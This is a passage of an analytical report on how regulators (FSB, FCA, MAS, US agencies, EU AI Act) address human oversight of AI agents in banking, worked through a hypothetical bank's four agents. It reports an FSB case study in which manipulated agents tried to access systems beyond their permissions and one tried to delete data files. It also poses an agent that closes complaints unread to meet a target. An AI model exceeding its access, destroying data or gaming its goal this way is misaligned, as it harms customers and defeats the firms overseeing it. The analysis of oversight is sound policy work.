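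### The Financial Stability Board's draft and final practices

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) published its draft practices on 10 June 2026 and the final version on 15 October. Under the draft, the right amount of human oversight depends on five features of each use of AI: materiality (how much it matters to the firm), risk, autonomy, complexity and explainability. The final version keeps all five, according to a Greek news report, InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026) ("FSB proposes risk-based human approval for AI agents").

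The list omits how soon anyone would learn of a mistake. Aldermere's execution agent and compliance agent could score the same on all five features, yet the execution agent needs a way to stop it quickly and the compliance agent needs people to search for cases it wrongly closed. A bank can count late discovery as part of "risk", but only if it thinks to do so. Explainability poses another problem, because an agent that is harder to explain presumably needs more oversight but gives its reviewer less information to judge it by.

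The final version is firmer about agents than the draft, which had already suggested approval for payments above a certain value and for steps outside the agent's original task. The FSB now says that more intensive oversight "will be critical" in higher-risk uses, and that firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek approval, according to a Reuters report carried by CNA. Aldermere's £50 refund ceiling is a clear trigger because software can apply it, unlike an instruction to ask when in doubt.

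The FSB also withdrew its draft advice that firms adapt their human resources controls to agents "in a way that treats them as synthetic employees". The final version warns instead that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. For example, an agent told to reduce the number of open complaints might close them unread, which a clerk would know not to do. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) quotes a further warning that an agent's capabilities can change when it gets new tools or prompts. A yearly appraisal suits a clerk but could miss such a change in an agent for months.

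DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) describes an FSB case study of tests at a large life insurer. In the tests, people could manipulate agents into trying to enter systems the agents had no permission to use, and one agent tried to delete data files.

The FSB said it strengthened its advice on agents because of comments on the draft, firms' growing interest in agents, and the particular risks and controls agents involve. JPMorgan Chase, one of about 120 respondents listed by the FSB (2026), wanted firms to be able to tell an agent's actions apart from those of a person or of ordinary software. This distinction is very important for deciding who was at fault. If Aldermere's service agent pays refunds through a clerk's login, the agent's mistakes will appear in the records as the clerk's.

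The draft says that firms should record who oversees each system at each stage, and that the people who monitor it after launch should not be the ones who built it. Software can do much of the monitoring, but "financial institutions and individuals retain ultimate accountability". The practices are not binding, but the law firm Skadden expects them to influence supervisors (*The FSB’s Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption*, 2026).

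### Britain: old duties and a responsible manager

The FCA has no separate rulebook for AI. It published examples of good and poor practice on 19 October 2026 without proposing new rules, according to National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* (2026). Firms must apply their existing duties, above all the Consumer Duty, which requires them to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers.

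The amount of human control depends on the particular use of AI, its risks and its possible impact. The FCA's publication also covers tools that only support staff decisions, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026). Aldermere's research agent is therefore covered even though it can't publish anything.

Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026) explains that a firm can't pass its responsibility to an algorithm or its vendor. The FCA also expects senior managers to be personally accountable for AI systems, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026). Under the Senior Managers Regime, the regulators can act against a manager if the firm broke a rule in her area and she didn't take reasonable steps to prevent it. If Aldermere's agent wrongly refused 1,000 refunds,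 the FCA could ask the manager responsible for customer service whether anyone had checked its refusals.

The FCA found that some firms had launched AI tools before deciding who was in charge of them, so staff had no clear way to raise problems. One firm did better by having an independent ethics panel review proposed uses before launch.

The FCA-commissioned Mills Review of July 2026 sets out a spectrum of AI autonomy with five roles for people, according to TLT's *FCA publishes landmark Mills Review into AI and retail financial services*. At one end a person operates the AI as a tool, and towards the other end they set boundaries, grant permissions and oversee results. The law firm Freshfields (2026) reads the review as preparation for a market where customers delegate to AI instead of just getting its help, and where accountability and redress therefore become much more complex.

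Suppose a customer's own agent moves her savings into an Aldermere account after Aldermere's agent misstates the withdrawal fee. She never saw the wrong figure, and a technology company supplied her agent. UK Finance (2025), the banks' trade body, said it was unclear how existing principles apply to agents, particularly on liability. The Mills Review leaves the Senior Managers Regime and the Consumer Duty unchanged, though A&O Shearman expects the FCA to clarify how they apply to autonomous AI (*Report issued by the Mills Review*, 2026). The FCA also plans a framework for agents' identity, delegated authority and accountability, which could settle some cases like this one.

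### Singapore and the United States

The Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines on AI risk in November 2025. A firm would rate each use of AI by its impact, its complexity and how heavily the firm relies on it, and scale its controls to match. Reliance includes how much the AI does without people. The board and senior management would be responsible for the ratings and controls.

In January 2026, another Singaporean body, the Infocomm Media Development Authority, published a framework for agents in all industries. The authority advises firms to restrict an agent's tools beforehand, to require human approval at checkpoints such as irreversible actions, and to monitor the agent while it runs. It also advises them to audit whether their human oversight works, a step many frameworks leave out.

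US banking agencies revised their guidance on model risk in April 2026, and the new text reportedly excludes generative and agentic AI. If so, the guidance could cover the software that creates money-laundering alerts but not the AI agent that closes them. The bank would still have to obey anti-money-laundering law and operate safely, but it would no longer have an obvious guide to how much testing the agent needs.

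FINRA, which supervises American brokers, warned in its 2026 oversight report that AI agents may act without human approval, exceed the authority their users meant to give them, and make multi-step decisions that are hard to trace. It suggested that firms consider where to put a human in the loop, track what agents do, and restrict their actions. These suggestions are not binding, but FINRA's supervision rule is, and it requires brokers to supervise their business properly whether staff or software does the work.

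### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU has the most specific general law on human oversight, but it covers surprisingly little of what Aldermere's agents do. Article 14 of the AI Act applies only to "high-risk" systems. Their makers have to design them so that people can:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves oddly
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
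- ignore, override or reverse that output
- stop the system safely.

These measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. Under Article 26, the firm using the system must assign people with the necessary competence, training and authority to oversee it. A bank that builds its own agent has both sets of duties.

In finance, the Act's high-risk list covers systems that assess people's creditworthiness, and those that assess risk and set prices for life and health insurance. It does not cover share trading, money-laundering alerts, investment research or ordinary customer service. The Act separately requires firms to tell customers that they are talking to an AI, unless that is obvious.

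The service agent would become high-risk if Aldermere let it judge whether a customer could afford a larger overdraft. The compliance agent can close thousands of alerts without coming under Article 14. The high-risk list is mainly about harm to people's rights and access to services, so it isn't a general ranking of how much damage an AI system can do.

The EU has postponed the duties for these listed uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The duties for high-risk AI built into products such as machinery start in August 2028. Even after the duties for listed uses start, a bank can meet the Act's duty to monitor a high-risk system by following the governance rules already in financial law.

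### Aldermere's four agents under these rules

The table includes the laws on trading and research covered earlier, because the general rules say so little about some of the agents.

| Agent | What the rules ask for | What they leave to the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Execution | Limits on orders, fast alerts and a kill switch | Whether the agent may choose a selling strategy without approval |
| Compliance | A bank that remains responsible for missed reports, and human oversight suited to the risk | How many closed alerts to reread |
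| Customer service | Good outcomes for British customers, and the bank's responsibility for what the agent tells them | The refund limit, and whether anyone checks refusals |
| Research | A named analyst who certifies her views in the United States, and a reasonable basis for the valuation | How long she spends, and whether she checks the plan before the agent writes the report |

Under the rules and guidance, a bank remains responsible whether it buys or builds an agent, and riskier uses need more control. Several of them also call for a record of what the agent did. Trading law is much more exact than the rest, probably because software can easily check an order's price and size.

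The FSB's draft connects the form of oversight to speed. It suggests human approval of every decision where accuracy matters more than a quick answer, such as a health insurance claim, and mentions complete shutdown as a way to disable algorithmic trading. Compliance falls in the large gap between these two examples, because a bank has time to approve every closure but may not have the staff.

### How to comply with a reviewer who checks nothing

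Suppose Aldermere's managers decide that a person must approve every alert the compliance agent recommends closing. Each of the 400 alerts that arrive overnight takes 20 minutes to review, so the bank needs nearly 17 people working an eight-hour day. It assigns two, who have 2.4 minutes per alert.

The investigators read the agent's summary and click "approve", because nobody could repeat its searches in 2.4 minutes. The arrangement still looks excellent on paper. The bank has classified the agent as high-risk and set a clear trigger for approval. Both investigators have had training and may reject any closure. The system logs each decision, and the responsible senior manager gets a monthly report that lists 100% of closures as reviewed by people.

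This would fall short of what the FSB and the FCA say they want. In its draft, the FSB says overseers need "sufficient ability, authority, and incentive to intervene", and the FCA wants meaningful oversight instead of box-ticking. But an examiner who saw only the policy and the monthly report would have little reason to object. The FSB's draft also calls for firms to investigate reviewers who always approve without changes, but two tired investigators could avoid that scrutiny by rejecting four notes a day at random.

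Article 14 wouldn't solve the problem even if it applied. It requires a design that lets people notice faults and override the system, and these investigators can already override anything. Neither Article 14 nor the FSB's draft sets a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. Aldermere could plant errors to measure the share its reviewers catch, and an examiner would learn more from that result than from the 100% figure in the report.

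EthicAI's *Response to Consultation* describes a similar gap between what firms attest to and what outside assessors observe. EthicAI sells such assessments, so it has an interest in reporting a gap. The gap is still plausible, because a bank can write a policy in a week but needs months of tests to know whether its reviewers catch anything.

An examiner who looks for human approvals might also make the opposite mistake, favoring a bank where a trader clicks through approvals for every order over a bank with tight limits and no human approval of each order, even though the second bank's clients are safer.

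### Flexible principles or fixed requirements

In January 2026, Britain's House of Commons Treasury Committee said that the "wait-and-see" attitude of the Treasury and the financial regulators to AI exposed consumers and the financial system to potentially serious harm. It wanted the Financial Conduct Authority to publish practical guidance by the end of 2026 on how consumer protection rules apply to AI and what senior managers have to do to meet their responsibilities. It also called for stress tests designed around AI.

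The Bank of England replied that it had already taken steps to assess the risks and strengthen the financial system. The FCA's Jessica Rusu had told the committee that the regulator didn't intend to "introduce prescriptive AI rules", according to Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *AI Regulation in Financial Services* (2025). After the committee reported, the FCA agreed to share examples of good and poor practice, which became the October publication. The FCA's chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, told the committee that month that he wanted to use existing powers fully before asking for new ones, Legal 500 reports. The government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* also favours rules based on outcomes over new regimes for AI.

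The best argument for flexibility may be that the FSB dropped its advice on synthetic employees after four months. If that advice had been law, many banks would have spent those months rewriting their personnel procedures, and repeal would probably have taken years. A fixed rule also has to fit very different kinds of work. Requiring a person to approve every action would be expensive for compliance alerts and impossible for share orders.

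GFMA (2026), a trade association for large financial firms, asked the FSB to keep its practices based on principles and not let them become prescriptive rules. Such firms want room to choose cheaper controls, but they also know their own systems better than a regulator does.

Better Markets, an American group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, argued in its response to the same consultation that a voluntary "menu" could end up validating whatever a firm already does. The firms choosing from the menu have a commercial reason to move fast. The group thinks firms tend to follow voluntary principles only about as far as they already intended to. The compliance desk with two investigators supports this argument, because its managers could describe their arrangement in the terms of every framework above without changing anything.

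Vague principles also leave careful firms unable to tell when they have done enough. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, five bodies with different mandates and legal powers produced material on AI relevant to British finance within 18 months. A large bank can pay lawyers to compare it all, but a small lender may guess what is required or give up on a useful agent. TheCityUK's *FCA review into the long-term impact of AI in retail financial services* reports that some of the lobby group's members would welcome illustrative examples from the FCA, while others want clarification only where somebody has shown a real problem.

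The committee has a point about senior managers. The FCA's examples are deliberately "illustrative, non-exhaustive", so the manager responsible for compliance at Aldermere still doesn't know whether rereading 1% of closed alerts counts as a reasonable step. But that doesn't mean the FCA should set the same percentage for everyone. The right sample depends on the agent's miss rate, the kind of customer and the harm from a missed case. A bank told to reread 5% could also meet the target by choosing the easiest files.

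Regulators could instead specify what a bank has to measure and leave it free to choose its controls. For example, they could require every bank that relies on human approval to test its reviewers with planted errors and report the results to supervisors. A bank whose two investigators caught 5% of the planted errors would then have to add staff, improve its software checks or take authority away from the agent. Banks could make the planted errors too easy to spot, so supervisors would need to inspect some of them. The tests would also take staff time, which is harder for a small firm to spare.

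The FCA is moving partway towards fixed reporting by extending firms' duty to report major incidents to significant AI failures and near-misses, it says. This will probably help least in compliance and research, where mistakes are more likely to go unnoticed and therefore unreported.
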